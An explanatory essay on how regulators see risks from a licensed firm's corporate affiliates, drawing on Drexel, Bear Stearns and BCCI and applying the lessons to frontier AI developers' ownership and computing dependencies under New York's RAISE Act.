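# Group-wide risk disclosure and what regulators can see of AI developers' affiliates

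## What a regulator needs to know about a corporate group

Group-wide risk disclosure is the practice of telling a regulator, or the public, about dangers to a licensed company that arise elsewhere in its corporate group. A regulator usually licenses one company, such as a bank, an insurer or a broker. That company often has a parent, which often owns other companies that need no licence and don't report to the regulator. If one of them fails, the licensed company may fail too. Financial supervisors have spent decades learning to spot such trouble early, and they built most of their tools after failures they had not foreseen. Several developers of the most capable AI systems also belong to larger groups or rely on other companies for computing, and a law that covers only the developer may leave regulators unable to see the rest of the group.

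### How a loss travels through a group

In an invented group, the parent, Alder Holdings, owns three companies. Alder Bank is the only one with a licence. Alder Trading speculates in commodities. Alder Property is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to own or finance one asset, in this case the office building that Alder Trading rents. The bank has assets of $1,000 million and owes its depositors $900 million. The $100 million difference is its capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The bank's regulator requires at least $60 million of capital.

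Alder Trading makes a bad bet and loses more than it owns. All of the bank's outside customers are still paying on time. The damage reaches the bank anyway:

- While the losses are still secret, Alder Holdings has the bank pay it a dividend of $25 million and passes the money to Alder Trading, which loses that as well. The bank's capital falls to $75 million.
- The bank had lent Alder Trading $30 million and recovers only $10 million. Capital falls to $55 million, already below the minimum.
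- Alder Property owes outside lenders $60 million, and the bank had guaranteed the debt. With its only tenant gone, Alder Property cannot pay. The building sells for $35 million, the bank covers the other $25 million, and capital falls to $30 million.
- Depositors read that "Alder" has collapsed and withdraw $190 million. To pay them the bank sells bonds worth $200 million in a hurry, at 5% below their value. Capital ends at $20 million.

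A regulator with only the bank's books would have found a loan and a guarantee, each small compared with $1,000 million of assets, but not the bet. The group's combined accounts would have included Alder Trading's losses but omitted the loan, because debts between members of a group cancel out when their accounts are combined. For this reason, the Joint Forum's *Intra-Group Transactions and Exposures Principles* (1999), produced jointly by the international bodies of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, advised supervisors to read both kinds of accounts.

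An intra-group transaction is a loan, guarantee, sale or service between companies of the same group. The Joint Forum did not object to such transactions in themselves, since a group that pools its cash or back office can save money and manage risk better. It was concerned about transactions that drain capital from the regulated company, are on terms an unrelated company would refuse, or exist to get around a rule. It surveyed ten financial conglomerates and found that some did little more than check their compliance with regulation. Their managers often thought further monitoring unnecessary because the same people controlled both sides of every transaction. That view is reasonable for a shareholder of Alder Holdings, but it should not reassure a depositor, because managers who understand both sides may still choose to save the trading company at the bank's expense.

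### Affiliates, control and supervision

An affiliate of a company is any person or company that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. All four Alder companies are affiliates of one another. This definition follows the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which covers the most advanced AI models, and financial law uses nearly the same one.

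That definition depends on "control", which the legislature left undefined. American securities law generally treats control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. The size of a shareholding is a poor guide to control. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI with a 26% stake, although Microsoft holds 27%. Of the two, only the foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard points out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026).

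Solo supervision is oversight of one licensed company by itself, while consolidated supervision is oversight of a whole group by one authority that can see its parent and affiliates. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes a definition of consolidated supervision under which the supervisor considers all the risks a bank runs, wherever the group books them. *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses "consolidated" for the bank and the other members of its "banking group", and "group-wide" for a view that also includes risks from companies outside the banking group. A commodity trader like Alder Trading might be inside or outside the banking group, which is a good reason to want both views.

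The committee's glossary, which Better Regulation reproduces, explicitly states that supervision of this kind covers more than accounting consolidation, which means showing another entity's assets and debts in a company's own accounts. If Alder Holdings arranged the ownership of Alder Property so that accountants left it out of the group's accounts, the bank's guarantee would still exist and a supervisor would still need to know about it.

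### Five sources of information about affiliates

A regulator can learn about a licensed firm's affiliates through reports the firm files, direct powers over the parent, licence conditions, public accounts and other authorities. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects bank supervisors to use all five (*The Core Principles and assessment criteria*, 2024).

Most routine information comes from the licensed firm's reports. The committee expects supervisors to be able to require them on a solo and a consolidated basis, both regularly and on demand, with details of guarantees, large exposures and dealings with related parties. The Joint Forum's *Principles for the supervision of financial conglomerates* (2012) went further and asked groups to measure, manage and report all material risks, including those from unregulated members. Alder Bank's reports would have listed the loan, the guarantee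 and the dividend. They would have mentioned the bet only if the form required it and Alder Trading had told the bank, and a subsidiary cannot make its parent or sister company share its records. Supervisors can check reports by visiting the bank or sending in outside experts, and can punish false ones, but the penalties apply to the bank and its managers, who may not have known the reports were false.

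Powers over a bank's parent address that weakness. Under the Basel criteria, a supervisor can review the activities of the parent and of the parent's other companies. It can also obtain information from any company in the wider group, whatever its business, if the information is material to the bank's condition or risks. Alder Bank's regulator could have asked Alder Trading for its positions that week. It could then have stopped payments to shareholders, such as the $25 million dividend, or ring-fenced the bank, which means blocking potentially harmful dealings between the bank and its parent or affiliates. These powers help only if someone first suspects a problem, and a parent in another country, with no licence of its own to lose, may be slow to reply.

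Licence conditions apply earliest. Before a bank opens, the licensing authority judges whether the structure of the bank and its wider group would hinder supervision. It also identifies the major shareholders, including the beneficial owners, who are the people or entities that actually hold an interest, even if someone else is named on paper. It can refuse a licence if the answers are inadequate and revoke it if they turn out to be false. Because the applicant badly wants the licence, the regulator's bargaining position is unusually strong. It could have forbidden Alder Bank to guarantee any of its affiliates' debts. Regulators of industries without licences have no equivalent opportunity. After opening, the bank must give advance notice of substantive changes to its structure, and a change in significant ownership requires either approval or immediate notification.

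Anyone can read a group's public accounts, including creditors, journalists and regulators with no powers over the group. But these accounts come out late and mostly give totals, and a privately held group may publish none. Alder's annual accounts might well have come out after the bank had failed. In 1999 the Joint Forum looked at the published statements of a small sample of conglomerates and found minimal disclosure of intra-group dealings. It suggested that groups publish details of their main internal relationships promptly, outside the yearly cycle.

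The last source is another authority. If a commodities regulator had been watching Alder Trading, it would have seen the bet without knowing that a bank stood behind it, while the bank's regulator did not know about the bet. The Basel criteria therefore call for arrangements to share information with authorities at home and abroad. For a banking group with material operations in several countries, the home supervisor sets up a supervisory college, a standing group of the authorities concerned. An authority that receives confidential information must protect it and may use it only for supervision, so the public doesn't see it. Authorities can also share only what one of them has already collected, so if nobody supervises Alder Trading, a college may learn nothing about it.

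### Where AI developers sit in their groups

The main AI developers occupy quite different places in their groups, as of late 2026:

- Google DeepMind is part of Google, which the listed company Alphabet owns.
- Meta builds its models inside the same listed company that runs Facebook and Instagram.
- xAI joined Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026); SpaceX has since folded its operations into an AI unit, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).
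- OpenAI's commercial company is under the control of the OpenAI Foundation, whose interest in it was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).
- Anthropic has a trust that elects a majority of its board and a founders' company that will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for a stock-market listing.

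A regulator looking at Meta or SpaceX would mostly want to know about the businesses around the AI work, such as advertising or rockets, and what happens to the AI work when those businesses need money. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the regulator would have more trouble establishing who can give orders.

### How an affiliate could change the risk from an AI developer

Alder Bank's troubles were financial, but a regulator of AI developers also worries about other kinds of harm. The RAISE Act is concerned with "catastrophic risk". The legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training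 took more than 10^26 computing operations. An affiliate matters to such a regulator if it changes how carefully the developer builds, tests or guards its models, which it could do in at least four ways.

Financial trouble elsewhere in a corporate group could lead an AI developer to cut safety work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities uses staff and computing power without bringing in immediate revenue, so it is an obvious place to save. In 2026 Musk told SpaceX's AI engineers that revenue per graphics processor (GPU, the chip that trains and runs AI models) mattered more than benchmark scores, and that people who wasted GPUs could lose their jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. The company also disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. This is evidence of an owner pressing an AI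 unit for cash, but the article doesn't mention safety testing. That such pressure weakens testing remains conjecture, though I expect few readers would find it far-fetched.

Owners may also press a developer to sell a model before the developer has finished checking it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes how Anthropic designed its share structure partly to insulate itself from investor pressure. The company also warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a near-term cost to shareholders, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026). These precautions are evidence that people inside the industry take the pressure seriously, but not that an owner has ever forced a release.

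Another company may hold something a developer cannot work without, as is already the case with computing. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, a direct competitor, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it, IBTimes UK reports. An earlier version of the deal, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, allowed either side to cancel, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that drew on SpaceX's prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reports that Google's contract with SpaceX has a similar exit, on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. A developer that lost its computing at such notice might have to choose between serving customers and testing its next model. SpaceX is not Anthropic's affiliate, because it does not control Anthropic and no common owner controls both, so a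 report limited to affiliates would leave out one of Anthropic's largest dependencies.

Ownership can also determine who gets access to a model. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX owned by then, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. The Standard reports that the two companies agreed on stronger protections in December.

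Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a more speculative case. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's safeguards. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to publish how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but a transfer to a sister company on the parent's orders would presumably count as authorised. Because the sister company had trained nothing, it would not be a frontier developer with duties of its own. This concern is based on the wording of the law, and no such incident is known.

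Finally, a group could move training to a company that the law does not cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, with $1 billion a year as an illustrative threshold. They raise the objection that a developer might spread its research spending over several companies so that none reaches the threshold, but they name no developer that has tried this.

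Under New York's Act, a frontier developer counts as large, and takes on heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so it can't avoid those duties by shifting sales to a sister company. The Act has no similar rule for adding up affiliates' computing. If two affiliates each did part of a training run, each could argue that it had used too little computing to be a frontier developer. The state could reply that the Act's definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, though it is unclear how broadly that phrase applies. The Act also covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If an affiliate trained a model outside the state and used it only there, for internal research, the model would fall outside the Act even if the research fed into products sold in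 New York.

Bank supervisors are familiar with restructuring to escape regulation, and the Basel criteria tell them to act when a bank does it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law could handle it in AI too. They argue that courts and agencies already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests of banking law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that attempted evasion would be easy to spot. That seems right for a developer that splits itself up publicly, but it is less convincing for one that quietly moves a training run to an affiliate abroad, because a regulator would first have to know that the affiliate exists.

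## Drexel Burnham Lambert: reports on a broker's affiliates

The Wall Street firm Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American brokers and stock markets, knew that Drexel had affiliates and had been monitoring the firm since it settled criminal charges in 1989. But the SEC did not know that Drexel's parent was taking hundreds of millions of dollars out of regulated subsidiaries until another agency told it, only eleven days before the parent filed for bankruptcy. Congress then required brokers to report on their affiliates but gave the SEC no power over the affiliates themselves. Bank regulators had long had both such reports and power over banks' affiliates.

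### How the parent drained the broker

Drexel was the leading dealer in junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrowers are risky. Its parent, the holding company Drexel Burnham Lambert Group, owned a broker-dealer, a government bond dealer and a commodities business. The broker-dealer traded securities for customers and for itself, and the SEC required it to keep a minimum of "net capital", roughly the assets it could sell quickly, less its debts and an allowance for falling prices. The holding company had no such requirement.

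It also had looser accounting. The broker had to value its bonds at market prices, so it showed losses as the junk-bond market fell in 1989. The holding company could keep private debt and bridge loans (short-term loans to a client until it can sell bonds) at their paper value. By the third quarter of 1989 it was stuck with an estimated $1 billion of them, according to Fromson (1990), in *The last days of Drexel Burnham*, and it depended on short-term borrowing to carry them. The crisis then unfolded over about three months:

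- In late 1989 Standard & Poor's cut its rating of the holding company's commercial paper, a kind of short-term IOU without collateral, and many buyers stopped renewing it. The holding company had also borrowed $650 million that year from its own commodities unit, which raised cash by borrowing gold from foreign central banks and selling it. By December the holding company could no longer repay the unit on demand.
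- Drexel nevertheless paid $262 million in year-end bonuses. SEC staff later concluded that these had hastened the bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fraud Is Possible in Drexel Bonuses*.
- In January 1990 the holding company borrowed about $220 million from the broker in roughly three weeks. Neither the SEC nor the New York Stock Exchange, which was responsible for examining the broker, knew about it. These details come from the SEC's own account, reprinted in FINRA's *Notice To Members 90-66* (1990), a circular from the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Fromson gives a total of about $400 million for the broker and the government-bond dealer together.
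- On 2 February the Federal Reserve Bank of New York heard about the transfers and told the SEC and the exchange.
- On 8 February exchange officials, after consulting the SEC's chairman, told Drexel's finance chief to take nothing more from the broker without the SEC's approval. The group had $400 million of debt falling due within two weeks and another $330 million in March.
- On 12 February the holding company missed a repayment, and its banks refused it a rescue loan. It filed for bankruptcy the next day.

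The Los Angeles Times' *Drexel Burnham Bankrupt* (1990), published on the day of the filing, dated the first transfers to the previous week. Later accounts put them in January, so the press evidently had incomplete information then.

The loans do not seem to have broken the SEC's capital rule. The broker held far more capital than its minimum, and the rule restricted withdrawals only once capital fell to an "early warning" level somewhat above that minimum. On the day of the bankruptcy, the SEC could still say that the broker was complying. The SEC thought the holding company would probably have kept withdrawing money until the broker reached the early warning level. That would have been dangerous for customers, because much of the broker's remaining wealth was in junk bonds that nobody could value reliably.

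After the stock-market crash of October 1987, the SEC's staff warned that the unregulated affiliates of large brokers often had less capital than the brokers, and that managers might divert a broker's capital to its affiliates. In June 1988 the SEC proposed legislation that would let it collect information about brokers' holding companies, but Congress had not passed it when Drexel failed.

Few people inside Drexel understood the situation either. Fromson reports that the finance chief and the chief executive did not tell the board how precarious the firm was, and that other department heads did not learn of the $650 million commodities loan until 8 February. This is a problem for any reporting system, because the person who fills in a broker's form may know no more about the parent than Drexel's department heads did.

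Once the regulators knew, they acted fairly quickly. The SEC requested and received financial information on the parent and other affiliates, although it had no authority to demand it. The exchange forbade the broker to lend to any related company without permission and set it a minimum capital of $150 million. *Securities Firms* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, states that no customer of the broker lost money, though some of the group's creditors did. The broker later went bankrupt as well.

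### Notice of withdrawals, and reports on affiliates

The first reform, a change to the net capital rule that took effect in May 1991, requires a broker to warn the SEC two business days before withdrawals that benefit its owners or affiliates exceed 30% of its excess capital, meaning the capital above its required minimum. If withdrawals exceed 20%, the broker must report them within two business days afterwards. Both thresholds apply to total withdrawals over 30 days, including unsecured loans to affiliates. The SEC can block withdrawals above the 30% level for up to 20 business days if they would endanger the broker or its customers.

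Drexel would have had to report under this rule. Fromson puts the firm's excess capital at $1 billion around the start of 1989. Even if the broker still had that much a year later, $220 million would have been 22% of it. If the excess had shrunk below about $730 million, which seems likely after a year of losses, Drexel would have had to give notice in advance. Brokers objected that the SEC was writing a rule for one unusual firm, and that Drexel's orderly closure showed that the old rules were adequate. They were right that customers were safe, but the SEC had learned of the loans only through a tip to another agency. The new rule required brokers to report loans of that size to the SEC themselves.

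The second reform was a duty to report on affiliates. The *Market Reform Act of 1990*, which became law that October, added section 17(h) to the Securities Exchange Act, the main U.S. law on securities trading. Brokers must now keep records of how they monitor and control risks from their "associated persons", which here means affiliated companies, not individuals. The records must also describe the activities and funding of any affiliate reasonably likely to have a material impact on the broker's finances or operations. The SEC can require summary reports up to four times a year and ask for more if it has reasonable concerns about the broker's condition.

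In 1992 the SEC put this into practice with two rules. Rule 17h-1T covers the records a broker keeps, and Rule 17h-2T covers the reports it files on Form 17-H. The "T" stands for temporary. The SEC planned to review the rules after two years, but they still have the "T". The SEC's *3235-0410 Supporting Statement* (2025) is part of the paperwork for continuing to collect the information.

A broker that holds customers' money or securities must report on its affiliates if its capital is at least $250,000. For other brokers, the threshold was $20 million in 1992, and an SEC order of June 2020 raised it to $50 million for those with less than $1 billion in total assets. A broker with no affiliates has nothing to report, and brokers that only sell products such as mutual funds or variable annuities are exempt. When the SEC adopted the rules, about 630 of the 5,600 brokers that dealt with the public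 were large enough to be covered, and many of those had no parent to report on.

**Which affiliates count.** The SEC uses the term "material associated person" for an affiliate that could seriously affect the broker. FINRA's *Notice To Members 92-45* (1992), which reprints the SEC's explanation, lists five factors: the legal relationship between the two companies, how much they depend on each other financially, how much the broker or its customers rely on the affiliate for services, how risky the affiliate's business is, and whether the affiliate can take capital out of the broker. Drexel's holding company would have qualified on nearly all of these factors. An outside supplier would not qualify, however much the broker relied on it.

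The broker first decides which affiliates are material, and the SEC can challenge that decision. Some brokers wanted to leave out affiliates in good financial health. The SEC refused, because a healthy parent can deteriorate suddenly and the broker's own credit may depend on the parent's reputation. It accepted that a parent mainly in manufacturing or retailing would not normally count as material. That exception saves companies a good deal of paperwork, but it would suit a group poorly if its non-financial parent had come to rely on the broker's cash.

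**What they report.** Form 17-H brings together:

- a chart of the group that marks the material affiliates;
- the broker's policies for controlling risks from affiliates, for funding itself and for trading;
- important lawsuits and arbitrations involving the broker or a material affiliate;
- "consolidated" accounts for the whole group, and "consolidating" accounts, which set out the figures of its separate companies before combining them;
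- figures on the material affiliates' trading positions, bridge loans, property loans and other exposures, and on borrowing by them and the broker that falls due within a year.

Consolidating accounts can show loans between companies in a group, which the combined figures omit. In Drexel's case they should have shown the $650 million that the holding company owed its commodities unit. The form's separate item on bridge loans and other unsecured credit would not have covered this debt, because that item excludes loans within the group.

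The policies are a weaker source because the rules do not require a broker to have any, and a broker without a policy can record that it has none. A regulator might still learn something from that answer.

The 2026 text of the SEC's *Risk assessment reporting requirements for brokers and dealers* requires a broker to file within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The chart is due once a year, and the broker must update the chart, policies and information on lawsuits quarterly only if something significant has changed. The form is not public, and nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to compel the SEC to release it. However, the SEC cannot withhold it from Congress, federal agencies that need it for their own work, or a court in a case that the government has brought.

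If Drexel's financial year matched the calendar year, these deadlines would have made its report for the third quarter of 1989 due on 29 November. That report would have shown the bridge loans and the short-term debt more than two months before the collapse, which was ample time for the SEC to start asking questions. The next report would have been due on 1 March 1990, sixteen days after the holding company went bankrupt. The January loans would not have appeared until the report after that, due at the end of May. Quarterly reports can therefore reveal a dangerous structure, but they are too slow to catch a parent withdrawing its subsidiary's funds, which is why the notice of withdrawals is important.

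According to a White House memorandum (1990) on the bill, the SEC told the administration that even a few days' warning from the reports could give it time to move customers' accounts to another firm. The SEC also praised the bill for avoiding "intrusive regulation". When GAO examined the new law two years later, the SEC still opposed supervising whole groups. It argued that such supervision would impose unnecessary costs, discourage companies from investing in brokers, and draw securities regulators into businesses such as factories and shops.

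The worry about investment was reasonable. In 1990 American Express put $750 million into its struggling Shearson Lehman brokerage group, and General Electric bought $750 million of high-yield bonds and bridge loans from its broker, Kidder Peabody. A regulator would not want to drive such owners away. But GAO objected that the SEC seemed to have decided information was enough before collecting any. GAO also pointed out that section 17(h) gave the SEC no new power to control the risks it found. The SEC could protect the broker's capital, but if a Form 17-H showed that a parent was borrowing recklessly, the SEC could not order the parent to stop.

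### What bank regulators can do

The Federal Reserve has supervised companies that own banks since the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. It collects more information than the SEC does under section 17(h), and much of it is public. Large holding companies file consolidated accounts, which are mostly public, on Form FR Y-9C every quarter, generally within 40 to 45 days. Form FR Y-6 provides an organisation chart and a list of the main shareholders each year. Companies report changes to the group's structure on Form FR Y-10, usually within 30 days, and a bank's dealings with its affiliates on Form FR Y-8, which is quarterly and confidential. When the SEC adopted its own rules, it accepted copies of Forms FR Y-9C and FR Y-6 for a broker's bank affiliates to avoid duplicate reporting.

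The Federal Reserve can also check the reports it receives by sending examiners to inspect the parent and its subsidiaries, although for a subsidiary with its own regulator, such as a broker, they rely on that regulator as far as they can. GAO wrote in 1992 that the Federal Reserve applied capital requirements to the whole group, decided which new businesses it could enter and could order it to stop an unsafe activity. The Federal Reserve also expected a parent to support its bank in trouble. The SEC could not make a comparable demand of a broker's parent, and Drexel's parent took money out of its broker.

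Two sections of the Federal Reserve Act limit what a bank can do for its affiliates, whatever its managers or supervisors think of the risk:

- Section 23A caps a bank's loans to an affiliate, guarantees on its behalf and purchases of its assets at 10% of the bank's capital for any one affiliate, and 20% for all of them together. Loans and guarantees need collateral worth between 100% and 130% of the amount, depending on its quality.
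- Section 23B requires a bank's dealings with affiliates to be on terms at least as good for the bank as it would get from an unrelated company.

The invented Alder Bank had capital of $100 million, so its loans and guarantees could have totalled at most $10 million for its trading affiliate and $20 million for all its affiliates. Its $30 million loan and $60 million guarantee would both have been illegal. Its $25 million dividend would not have counted towards these limits, because separate rules govern what a bank may pay its shareholders.

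Drexel's loans would also have failed the test. Even if the broker had owned all of the $1.4 billion in capital that Fromson reports for the firm at the end of 1988, it could have lent its parent at most $140 million, but it lent $220 million. The parent would also have needed good collateral, and its banks had already rejected what it could offer.

Fixed limits are useful because they apply before a supervisor notices a problem. But the Federal Reserve can grant exemptions. In August 2007, early in the last financial crisis, it allowed Citigroup's and Bank of America's main banks to exceed the limit, up to $25 billion each, to finance customers of their brokerage affiliates. The exemptions may have been sensible in a panic, but they loosened the limits when the affiliates most wanted the money.

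GAO explained the difference between the two systems mainly by their purposes. The government insures bank deposits, so taxpayers may bear the cost if an affiliate causes a bank to fail. The SEC aimed to return customers' property when a broker failed, not necessarily to prevent the failure. The SEC's lighter system achieved that aim at Drexel, but it was less suited to a firm whose failure might damage the whole financial system.

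### The SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks

By 2004 the SEC had changed its mind about supervising some groups as a whole. Its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme covered the five largest independent investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The banks faced extra regulation under European rules unless they had a group-wide supervisor, which gave them a reason to join. The SEC could not force them to, so it also offered their brokers a more favourable way to calculate capital, based on the firms' own risk models. In return, each parent company agreed to let the SEC examine it, to report on the whole group, and to calculate the group's capital by the international standards for banks.

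The SEC could now see far more than Form 17-H would have shown it, and it knew a good deal about Bear Stearns before the firm ran short of cash in March 2008. Lenders and customers withdrew money so fast that Bear's ready money fell from about $18 billion on Monday 10 March to about $2 billion on Thursday. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm that weekend, with the Federal Reserve's support.

The SEC's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that the programme had failed in its oversight of Bear Stearns. Before the collapse, SEC staff knew that the firm was heavily concentrated in mortgage securities, managed mortgage risk poorly, and had about $33 of assets for every $1 of its own capital, but they did not make it reduce these risks. The programme did not limit borrowing relative to capital. The Inspector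 General also found that the SEC had admitted four of the five firms to the programme before it finished inspecting them.

The supervisors had a detailed view of Bear that its investors lacked. The Inspector General also found that another part of the SEC had been slow to complete its review of Bear's annual report for 2006, and thought that this had deprived investors of useful information about the firm's exposure to risky mortgages. Better disclosure might even have calmed some of the rumours that fed the run on the firm.

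The Inspector General did not claim that any of these faults caused the collapse, and Bear had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, emphasised this in March 2008, when he attributed Bear's fate to a loss of confidence rather than a lack of capital. On this account, the SEC had the right numbers but applied the wrong test to them, because the liquidity requirement rested on the assumption that a firm with good collateral could always borrow against it, and in March 2008 lenders refused to make even those loans.

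In his reply to the Inspector General in September, however, Cox agreed that the programme had been flawed from the start, and blamed its voluntary nature. Congress had never given the SEC authority over investment banks' parents, and a firm that could leave at any time had less reason to obey. He closed the programme the same day. By then Bear had been sold, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

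I find Cox's explanation only partly convincing. The SEC lacked authority over the parents, but it regulated their brokers and had granted them a valuable privilege, which it could have withdrawn or made conditional. It had no authority over Drexel's parent either, yet it had stopped the parent's withdrawals by controlling the broker the parent had come to depend on.

The SEC could not see the risk at Drexel in time, but it acted within a week of learning about it. More frequent reports would have helped there. They would have done little at Bear Stearns, where the SEC saw much of the risk and did not act. In that case the SEC needed clear authority, better tests and a willingness to use both.

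Acting was also harder in Bear's case because the SEC had seen the danger earlier. By February 1990 anyone who looked at Drexel's debts could tell that it was in trouble. In 2006 the SEC would have had to tell a profitable firm that was obeying every rule to give up some of its most lucrative business because of losses that might never come. A supervisor that can only ask for information would struggle to win that argument. Insurance regulators, who later adopted a confidential report on risks across a group, also had to decide what they could do with the information.

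## BCCI and FTX: groups that no supervisor saw whole

Drexel's broker had one main regulator, which lacked information about the parent. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which collapsed in 1991, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, each dealt with several authorities, none of which was responsible for the whole group. After BCCI, bank supervisors adopted rules that let them refuse a licence to a group they could not see into. FTX is evidence for another kind of protection, because customers of one regulated subsidiary kept their money even though its regulator knew little about the rest of the group. FTX's bankruptcy also changed who owned part of Anthropic.

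### How BCCI hid its losses

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, BCCI SA in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas in the Cayman Islands. Neither bank did much business where it was licensed. A Treasury minister told the House of Commons that BCCI SA had 47 branches in 13 countries, BCCI Overseas had 63 in 28 countries, and the group's other subsidiaries and affiliates had 255 offices (Hansard, 1992). Abedi and his senior managers ran the whole group from London.

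Until 1987 BCCI also split its audits between two firms. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank, and neither had the right to examine the whole group. This split could hide losses. In a hypothetical case, a customer owes the Luxembourg bank $50 million and cannot pay. The Cayman bank lends $50 million to a front company, which passes the money to the customer, who repays the Luxembourg bank. The group has still lost $50 million, but one auditor finds a loan repaid in full and the other finds a new loan to an apparently healthy borrower.

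BCCI falsified its accounts for years. It invented loans, left some deposits out of its books, sent money in circles through affiliates, and got large customers to confirm false balances to the auditors. If a borrower paid no interest, BCCI often added the interest to the debt. In 1985 it had to admit to losses of about $500 million, roughly its entire capital, in its treasury, which invested its spare cash. BCCI blamed reckless trading by one officer, who later told associates that the "losses" were really years of false bookkeeping coming to light.

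BCCI covered part of the 1985 shortfall with $150 million from a staff fund at ICIC, a set of Cayman companies closely tied to BCCI. BCCI's managers had described one of these companies, ICIC Holdings, as a dormant shell. After a tip from an informant, the auditors at Price Waterhouse found that it was active and had substantial losses, as Blackhurst reported in The Independent. Accountancy Age's *BCCI* reports that a British disciplinary body later fined Price Waterhouse £150,000, plus £825,000 in costs, because its audits for 1987 to 1989 had not properly disclosed the relationship between BCCI and ICIC.

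By then Price Waterhouse was the sole auditor. Ernst & Whinney had asked in 1986 to take over the whole audit, and then resigned. Having one auditor for the group was an improvement, but Price Waterhouse did not conclude until early 1990 that senior managers had lied to it. Each year before that, it complained about missing paperwork and unpaid interest but approved the accounts.

### Four supervisors, none in charge

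The US Senate investigated BCCI under Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown. Their chapter on the supervisors, *The Regulators*, describes how little each authority could see, or wanted to:

- Luxembourg licensed the holding company and one of the main banks. By its own account, 98% of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction. It had no right to obtain the records that BCCI kept in London.
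- The Cayman Islands licensed the other main bank but did not regulate the banks it licensed, which is why banks went there.
- The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank for others to supervise. In 1980 it denied BCCI full recognition as a bank but let it take deposits. Its examiners first visited the London treasury in December 1985, and one official wrote afterwards that BCCI's real head office was on six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street.
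- The Federal Reserve had no jurisdiction over BCCI's American branches, because individual states had licensed them. In 1981 it approved the sale of the bank later called First American after the buyers assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing them. This was untrue, and BCCI secretly owned the bank.

In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI put its British business into a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead supervisor. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later told Parliament, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." This was sensible for the Bank, since a lead supervisor takes the blame for whatever it fails to see. But every other authority could give the same reason, so the difficulty of supervising BCCI kept it from being closely supervised.

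Luxembourg then pressed for a supervisory college, which first met in 1988 with members from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. BCCI's chief executive, Swaleh Naqvi, argued against adding the Americans and others, saying a larger college would be unmanageable. In spring 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of BCCI's largest borrowers were not even paying interest. Neither the Bank of England nor Luxembourg asked for any specific action in response.

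Supervisors' ignorance explains much less of what happened after April 1990, when Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank supported a rescue in which the government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family was BCCI's main owner, promised $1.2 billion and a guarantee against losses. It kept the findings from depositors and let BCCI move its head office and records to Abu Dhabi. It also withheld details of BCCI's loans against First American shares from the Federal Reserve, which delayed the Fed's full investigation by about eight months. The Bank's governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, argued that even a hint of official doubt would have destroyed BCCI, and that individual acts of fraud were too common at banks to justify closing one each time. He was probably right about the effect of a hint, but people went on depositing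 money in a bank whose supervisors knew it had a large shortfall in its accounts.

The Bank changed its mind in June 1991. By then Price Waterhouse had reported fraud on a significant scale, involving many people inside and outside BCCI, and the Manhattan district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, was weeks away from an indictment. On 5 July, at the Bank's initiative, supervisors closed BCCI around the world, when it had roughly a million depositors.

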